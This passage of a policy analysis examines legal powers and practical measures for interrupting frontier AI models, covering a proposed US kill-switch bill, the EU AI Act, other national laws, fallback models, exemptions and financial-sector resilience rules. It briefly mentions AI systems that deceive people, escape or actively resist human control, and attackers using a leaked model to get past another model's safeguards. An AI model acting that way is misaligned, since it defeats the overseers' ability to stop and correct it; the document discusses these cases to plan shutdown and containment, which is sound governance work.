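Violating an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that defied an emergency order for a month could owe about $600 million, close to the maximum EU fine of €600 million in the earlier example. The US penalty would keep growing, which gives a rich company more reason to comply quickly.

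Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to use the power badly. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately, and he fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His first objection has some force, since the agents at Hugging Face had done their damage before OpenAI knew of their role. But a slow power may still be useful against a hazard that lasts for weeks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a separate concern about whether businesses could keep operating after an order. The bill's clauses on backups and critical infrastructure could address this only if the Secretary turned them into firm rules.

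The bill isn't law, and Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, just elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but calls the timing and scope of any law uncertain under divided government. In September, Senator John Kennedy was planning his own kill-switch bill, and Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) found no timetable for a vote.

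A similar, earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly" shut down a covered model, its training and any versions of it that they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. As Perez recounts, developers would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when shutting down a model. SB 1047 went further than the federal bill in applying this requirement to the shutdown itself, but it left the judgement to the developer, which might not know who depended on the model.

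### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Of these, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision that applies to the general-purpose model on which a system is built.

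Counting out of forty slightly understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the instruments are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and treating them as one would make the count seven out of 28. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which nobody would expect to be legally binding. The survey also leaves out general laws such as the GDPR and export controls, including the legal bases of the Italian order and the June 2026 order.

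The seven differ greatly in what they allow. Under the older Korean act, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A company must comply unless it has "good cause", which a provider could perhaps claim by arguing that hospitals would lose a vital service. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in an emergency. California's law is much narrower. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours.

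Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident, if necessary by suspending or recalling the system, and lets the authorities order them to do so. Systems already in service have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can still suspend a system during that period if it may cause serious harm. China's 2026 measures on human-like chat services require providers to warn users before ending a service, but they don't apply to a frontier model as such.

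Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but no plan for stopping a model that is already running. He also concludes that no instrument fully sets out how companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep or when service may resume.

### Losses in countries that have no say

The country where a frontier model's developer is based has the widest power to stop the model. The US government cut off customers everywhere from Fable 5 with one letter to the developer in San Francisco. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market but can't close an endpoint that serves Brazil. None of these laws lets a government order a foreign developer to keep a model running because hospitals in its country need it.

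The Kill Switch Act would leave this imbalance in place. The Secretary would consult other US officials but no foreign government. Even the clause on critical infrastructure probably wouldn't protect foreign services, because US homeland-security law defines the term as systems vital to the United States. A Polish electricity company might receive a notice that it was about to lose access to its model, but it could not appeal.

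This can distort even careful officials' decisions. In the previous section, stopping an established model cost $900 million, which was justified only if the chance of a $10 billion attack was at least 11.25 percent. Suppose 60 percent of the disruption would happen abroad and the regulator counts only the $360 million at home. If the attack would hit only the regulator's own country, the threshold falls to 4.5 percent, so the regulator will sometimes impose a stop that does more expected harm than good. If 90 percent of the attack's damage would happen abroad, the threshold rises to 45 percent, and the regulator may leave a very dangerous model running.

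Perez explains that if one EU country acts against an AI system that breaks the rules, and the measure is found to be justified, every member state must restrict the system. Privacy law limits how far one country can act alone. Italy could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. The company now has its main European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority normally leads. Another country can take urgent measures only on its own territory and for no more than three months.

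The EU and the United States have no comparable arrangement. If someone in a third country used an American model to attack German power stations, Germany could restrict the model at home, but the attacker's requests would still go through. German officials could ask the US government or the developer to close the endpoint, but they couldn't order either to do it.

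## Ways to make an interruption less costly

If hospitals and banks could manage without an AI model for a fortnight, a regulator would have less reason to hesitate before stopping it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this "resilience to containment measures" and expects decision-makers to authorise a shutdown more readily when they know the damage will be manageable. The paper is mainly about more drastic steps, such as cutting off power or networks to contain an AI system that has escaped human control, and offers no evidence of how officials behave. But the argument fits the decision rule, under which halving the cost of disruption halves the probability of harm needed to justify a stop.

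Making interruptions less disruptive may also make them more frequent and less careful. Fable 5 was easy to replace, and officials stopped it about a day after a warning whose seriousness is still disputed. A good fallback limits the damage from both justified and mistaken stops, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a stop is justified.

### Returning to an earlier version

When a provider withdraws a model, it can keep the previous version running and redirect customers' requests to it. This is probably the best protection against common-mode loss, because it helps even customers who have made no plans, and it keeps displaced requests away from rival providers. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, someone has used a model to design a pathogen. Safety-critical users keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the fault.

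The provider bears most of the direct cost, because it has to postpone the old version's retirement, keep it secure and test that requests can be redirected to it. It may not need more machines, since stopping the newer model frees the ones it ran on. Vendors have to keep their old prompts and tests, which takes little effort if they save them at each upgrade. But if a scheduling vendor has since begun sending the model a patient's entire correspondence, the older version may not be able to take in that much text.

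The earlier version may also share the flaw, depending on the hazard. If the new model is dangerous because it is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, its weaker predecessor is probably safer. If the new model deceives people because of how the developer trained it, the predecessor may well have had the same training. The developer in the antiviral scenario therefore kept its earlier models offline until it had checked them. A developer could shorten that wait by testing its fallback model for known hazards in advance, but it can't test for hazards nobody has thought of.

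### A second provider behind a common gateway

An earlier version of the model doesn't help if an order covers everything a provider sells. A vendor then needs another company's model. It can connect to both through a gateway, so that most of its software stays the same whichever model it uses. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper about AI in regulated firms, calls designing for substitution the most valuable contribution security architects can make.

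The vendor pays for the fallback, which needs a second contract and a second set of prompts and tests. Shelby advises firms that may need to switch providers not to use features that only one provider offers. To keep the fallback working, the vendor could send it 5 percent of ordinary requests every day. With 1,000 bookings a day, the fallback would handle 50. If it got one in ten wrong, staff would discover the problem by correcting five bookings that day, rather than 100 on the first day of an interruption.

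Two providers may share a data centre. Anthropic has agreed to lease computing power from SpaceXAI, for example, so a vendor that uses Grok as its backup for Claude may depend on the same building for both. A fire or power cut there could interrupt both models. Sharing a building matters much less if a regulator closes one model's endpoint, because the machines keep running.

Spare capacity is a more serious problem, since the remaining providers may not have enough when everyone moves at once. A vendor can pay a fixed fee to reserve capacity with its second provider. It could use that capacity for work that can wait, such as monthly reports, and drop that work in an emergency. The vendor should check that the provider hasn't promised the same machines to other customers. A provider might do this because customers rarely need their spare capacity on the same day, but in an interruption they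 would.

A second provider also fails when several models share the hazard, because customers would be moving to a model with the same problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get past the safeguards of a rival's model. The rival withdraws its model, and companies and regulators then meet to discuss whether other models must also be withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that most models above a certain size, or of a certain design, may have the same dangerous ability.

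Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. This would reduce the number of organisations that one order could affect, but it wouldn't protect them from a flaw that all the models share.

### Staff and software that can take over

A fallback without AI works even if every frontier model is unavailable. Shelby calls a dependency "degradable" if the service can continue in a reduced form without the model, and "irreducible" if it can't continue at all. A bank's dependency is degradable if it uses a model to answer customers' first questions but still employs enough call-centre staff to handle them. Another bank's dependency is irreducible if it has replaced its rule-based software for monitoring payments with an AI model and scrapped the old software. That bank could have kept the old software as a backup and updated its rules.

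Dependence can become irreducible without anyone deciding that it should. The first bank may cut its call-centre staff each year because the model is working well, until too few remain to take over. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the organisation no longer has the people or skills to use it.

The organisation using the model normally pays for this protection, and matching the model's full output would be expensive. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain only a minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, during an AI interruption. Regulators would set the minimum for each sector.

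The payments operator that receives 1,000 disputes a day could handle only 200 without its model. Suppose 300 of them are urgent and a trained officer can handle 20 a day. The operator would need five more officers to cover the urgent cases, compared with 40 to cover everything. Those five could normally do other work and spend one day a month practising on disputes. The other 700 cases a day would still pile up, reaching 7,000 after ten working days, so this minimum service could only be a temporary substitute for the model.

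US rules already require emergency or recovery plans for patient data, electricity grids and banks, but Perez finds none that requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI. The backup clause in the AI Kill Switch Act would only make officials consider such a requirement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that for a few uses, such as launching nuclear weapons, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

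### Keeping safety-critical users connected

A provider can approve a list of safety-critical customers in advance and, during an interruption, keep the model running only for them. This protects against the most serious losses, and the provider can do it quickly if the list already exists. In June 2026, the government took two weeks to approve such a list for Mythos 5.

The provider has to vet applicants for exemptions, and exempt customers need better security than usual. If a hospital uses the model through a vendor, the vendor also has to keep the hospital's requests in a separate account, because exempting the vendor's main account would exempt all its other customers too. Many organisations would presumably claim to be critical, and each exemption would make the interruption less effective.

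Exempting critical users from a shutdown reduces the disruption but also averts less of the harm. In the earlier example, stopping an established model was justified if the chance of a $10 billion attack was at least 11.25 percent. Suppose that exemptions lower the cost of stopping it from $900 million to $300 million, and the share of the harm averted from 80 to 60 percent. The threshold falls to 5 percent. But if attackers can hijack the exempt accounts, the shutdown may avert only 20 percent of the harm, which would raise the threshold to 15 percent, higher than for a full shutdown.

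In O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario, the developer feared that approved customers' accounts could be hijacked, so it withdrew the model from them too. It first helped the safety-critical ones move to simpler systems or human operators. Approved customers therefore still need a fallback. A provider could reduce the risk of hijacking by limiting what each exempt account can do. For example, a hospital account that could return only dates and times would be of little use to someone designing a pathogen.

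### Giving notice and stopping in stages

Advance notice gives customers time to activate their fallbacks and lets agents finish the step they are on. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the developer contact safety-critical customers first and explain their options for replacing the model. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The developer needs to work out beforehand which customers belong in each group.

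If customers are given notice of an interruption, the model may do harm in the meantime. If the expected harm is $2 million an hour, six hours' notice costs $12 million, which is worthwhile if it saves customers more than that. However, attackers can read the announcement too. If they rush to use the model before it is interrupted and the expected harm rises to $10 million an hour, the same notice costs $60 million. Notice is therefore best suited to faults that do damage slowly and don't involve an adversary.

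Organisations can also make a sudden stop less damaging by delaying when an agent's actions become final. Perez suggests, for example, holding transfers before they settle or keeping deleted files recoverable. In the earlier pension example, staff could have restored the 50 missing payment orders if the old bank had waited a day before carrying out each cancellation. Delays slow down every affected transaction, so Perez would require them only where the potential harm justifies it.

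A staged stop also requires several companies to act in the right order. Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company whose cooperation is needed. Voluntary cooperation can be fragile. A participant in the effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

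Customers also need to know how long a stop might last. Perez would make emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials justified them again, and would require each order to state the conditions for restoring the model. A bank could then decide whether to wait or start moving its work elsewhere.

### Contracts, refunds and shared losses

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and to require customers in sensitive fields to maintain a fallback. Reserving that right mostly protects the developer. It may help the developer act sooner, but it doesn't prevent disruptions such as cancelled appointments. Requiring a fallback could prevent such disruptions, although the researchers concede that customers may ignore the requirement or build an inadequate backup.

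Contracts further down the chain can also leave a loss with the wrong company. A vendor that promises a hospital 99.9 percent availability can be offline for less than nine hours a year, and a two-week interruption lasts 336 hours. If Anthropic's contract excuses the interruption and the vendor's doesn't, the vendor has to compensate the hospital and can't recover the money from Anthropic.

The developer could compensate customers for an interruption. O'Brien and colleagues suggest credits for individual subscribers and possibly compensation for commercial customers' business losses. But a developer that owed hundreds of millions of dollars after every interruption would be reluctant to interrupt the model, so O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide how to handle these costs before deployment.

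They also suggest that developers could pool large losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance associations called protection and indemnity clubs. Suppose five developers each have a 4 percent chance per year of losing $500 million by having to withdraw a model. Expected claims would total $100 million a year, so each developer would contribute $20 million a year. If one shared flaw forced all five to withdraw their models, claims would total $2.5 billion, or 25 years of contributions. A club would also need rules to stop careless developers from relying on careful ones. The hospital would get nothing unless the club covered customers too.

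### Rehearsing the stop

A rehearsal can show whether a fallback works. The scheduling vendor could switch off its model for an hour on a quiet afternoon and see whether appointments still reach a receptionist. This would take some of the vendor's staff time and slow the hospital down for an hour, but discovering the fault in an emergency would be much worse.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers train staff for both likely and especially dangerous events, and decide in advance who may act if senior managers are unavailable. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause. Developers should also rehearse bringing a model back. AWS had no established recovery procedure when its server-management system became overloaded in October 2025.

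Small drills can give false confidence. They can't show whether a second provider could take everyone's traffic, and staff who know the date may put extra people on duty. A provider could test more realistically by moving a tenth of its traffic at once, with the agreement of its customers and its rivals. Rivals may not want to coordinate this closely unless a regulator is involved.

### What finance has already built

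Financial regulators have faced the same problem with banks' other suppliers. In the UK, financial firms have to identify their important services, set the longest disruption each could tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby argues that these rules already cover AI but that firms often overlook this. He says one group of staff checks whether a model is fair and accurate, another plans for disruption, and the two rarely share a register. He cites no survey showing how common this is, but the distinction is useful because a model that passes every test of trustworthiness can still be impossible to replace.

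Under one proposal, firms would list every AI component and the service it supports, then rank each component by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it. They would also set an error level at which they treat a model as failed, because a limit on hours offline would miss a model that stays online but slowly gets worse. A firm that regularly switched to its fallback when a model reached that error level would be better prepared for an interruption.

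The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to their supervisors. The register shows which suppliers support critical functions and how easily the firm could replace them. DORA also lets authorities, as a last resort, order firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, but the authorities must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the firms' operations. Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require such an assessment.

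EU supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers critical enough for direct oversight. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google develops frontier models, so direct oversight has covered one AI developer's cloud business since then. The supervisors update the list annually and may add others.

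The UK's critical third parties regime similarly lets the Treasury designate companies whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In July 2026, Shelby reported only that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

Regulators introduced bank resolution plans after the 2008 financial crisis so that a large bank could fail without stopping payments. A plan identifies the functions that have to continue and the staff, systems and contracts they need. The authorities can then transfer those functions to a buyer or a temporary "bridge bank". When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, US regulators had a bridge bank open by Monday. Authorities don't always use the plans, however. That same month, Swiss authorities arranged a takeover of Credit Suisse instead of using the resolution they had prepared.

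A developer could write a similar plan, naming the functions its customers can't do without and the earlier version that would take them over. But an insolvent bank's payment service is normally harmless, while the service that a model's customers need may itself be the hazard. In that case, there would be nothing safe to transfer.

### A map of who depends on a model

| Source | What a regulator could learn | What would be missing |
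|---|---|---|
| DORA registers | Which suppliers support financial firms' critical functions, and some of the subcontractors behind them | The model and version, and everyone outside finance |
| UK critical third parties regime | How a designated company serves the financial sector | Companies the Treasury has not designated, and most indirect users |
| Bank resolution plans | Which of a bank's functions have to continue, and what they need | Dependence that many banks share |
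| Shelby's proposed register | Each AI component in a firm, the service it supports and its fallback | Other firms' dependence, unless somebody combines the registers |

DORA's registers are the closest to a usable map, because supervisors can combine them across firms. But an entry for AWS doesn't show whether a bank uses it for Claude, another company's model or an ordinary database. A regulator about to stop one version of Claude would need to know which services use that version, how long each can run without it, and when staff last tested the fallback. Shelby's register would include much of this, but he acknowledges that a single firm can't see how many others share its supplier. A supervisor would therefore have to collect the registers, as DORA already allows for supplier contracts.

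Hospitals and tax offices are outside finance and would need an equivalent record of which organisations depend on which models. Vendors could supply most of the information. If the scheduling vendor reported that it used Claude and served 300 hospitals, that one entry would reveal a dependence the hospitals themselves might not know about. The record would go out of date whenever a vendor changed models, and it would need strong protection because an attacker could use it to choose which model to disable.

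### Planning for an emergency

Government planning for AI emergencies tends to start with the dangerous system, whereas financial regulators start with a service and plan how to keep it running. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers set out how to escalate a warning, practise regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and coordinate with developers and other countries.

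These recommendations would help officials decide sooner and more consistently, but a hospital would still need its own plan for working without the model. Gruetzemacher connects the two kinds of planning by proposing that the threshold for using a containment measure should roughly equal the damage it would do. Officials would need some version of the missing map to apply this to a frontier model.

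Gruetzemacher also says that accidents call for automatic circuit-breakers, while an AI system that actively resists control calls for deliberate escalation by people. An automatic stop gives customers no notice, so their fallbacks would have to start automatically too.

The authority that orders a stop also needs a fallback. Perez would require it to have a plan for working without the systems it may order stopped. The June 2026 order, for example, cut off the National Security Agency. If the officials managing an interruption used the same model to sort incident reports, they would lose it just as hospitals began to call.
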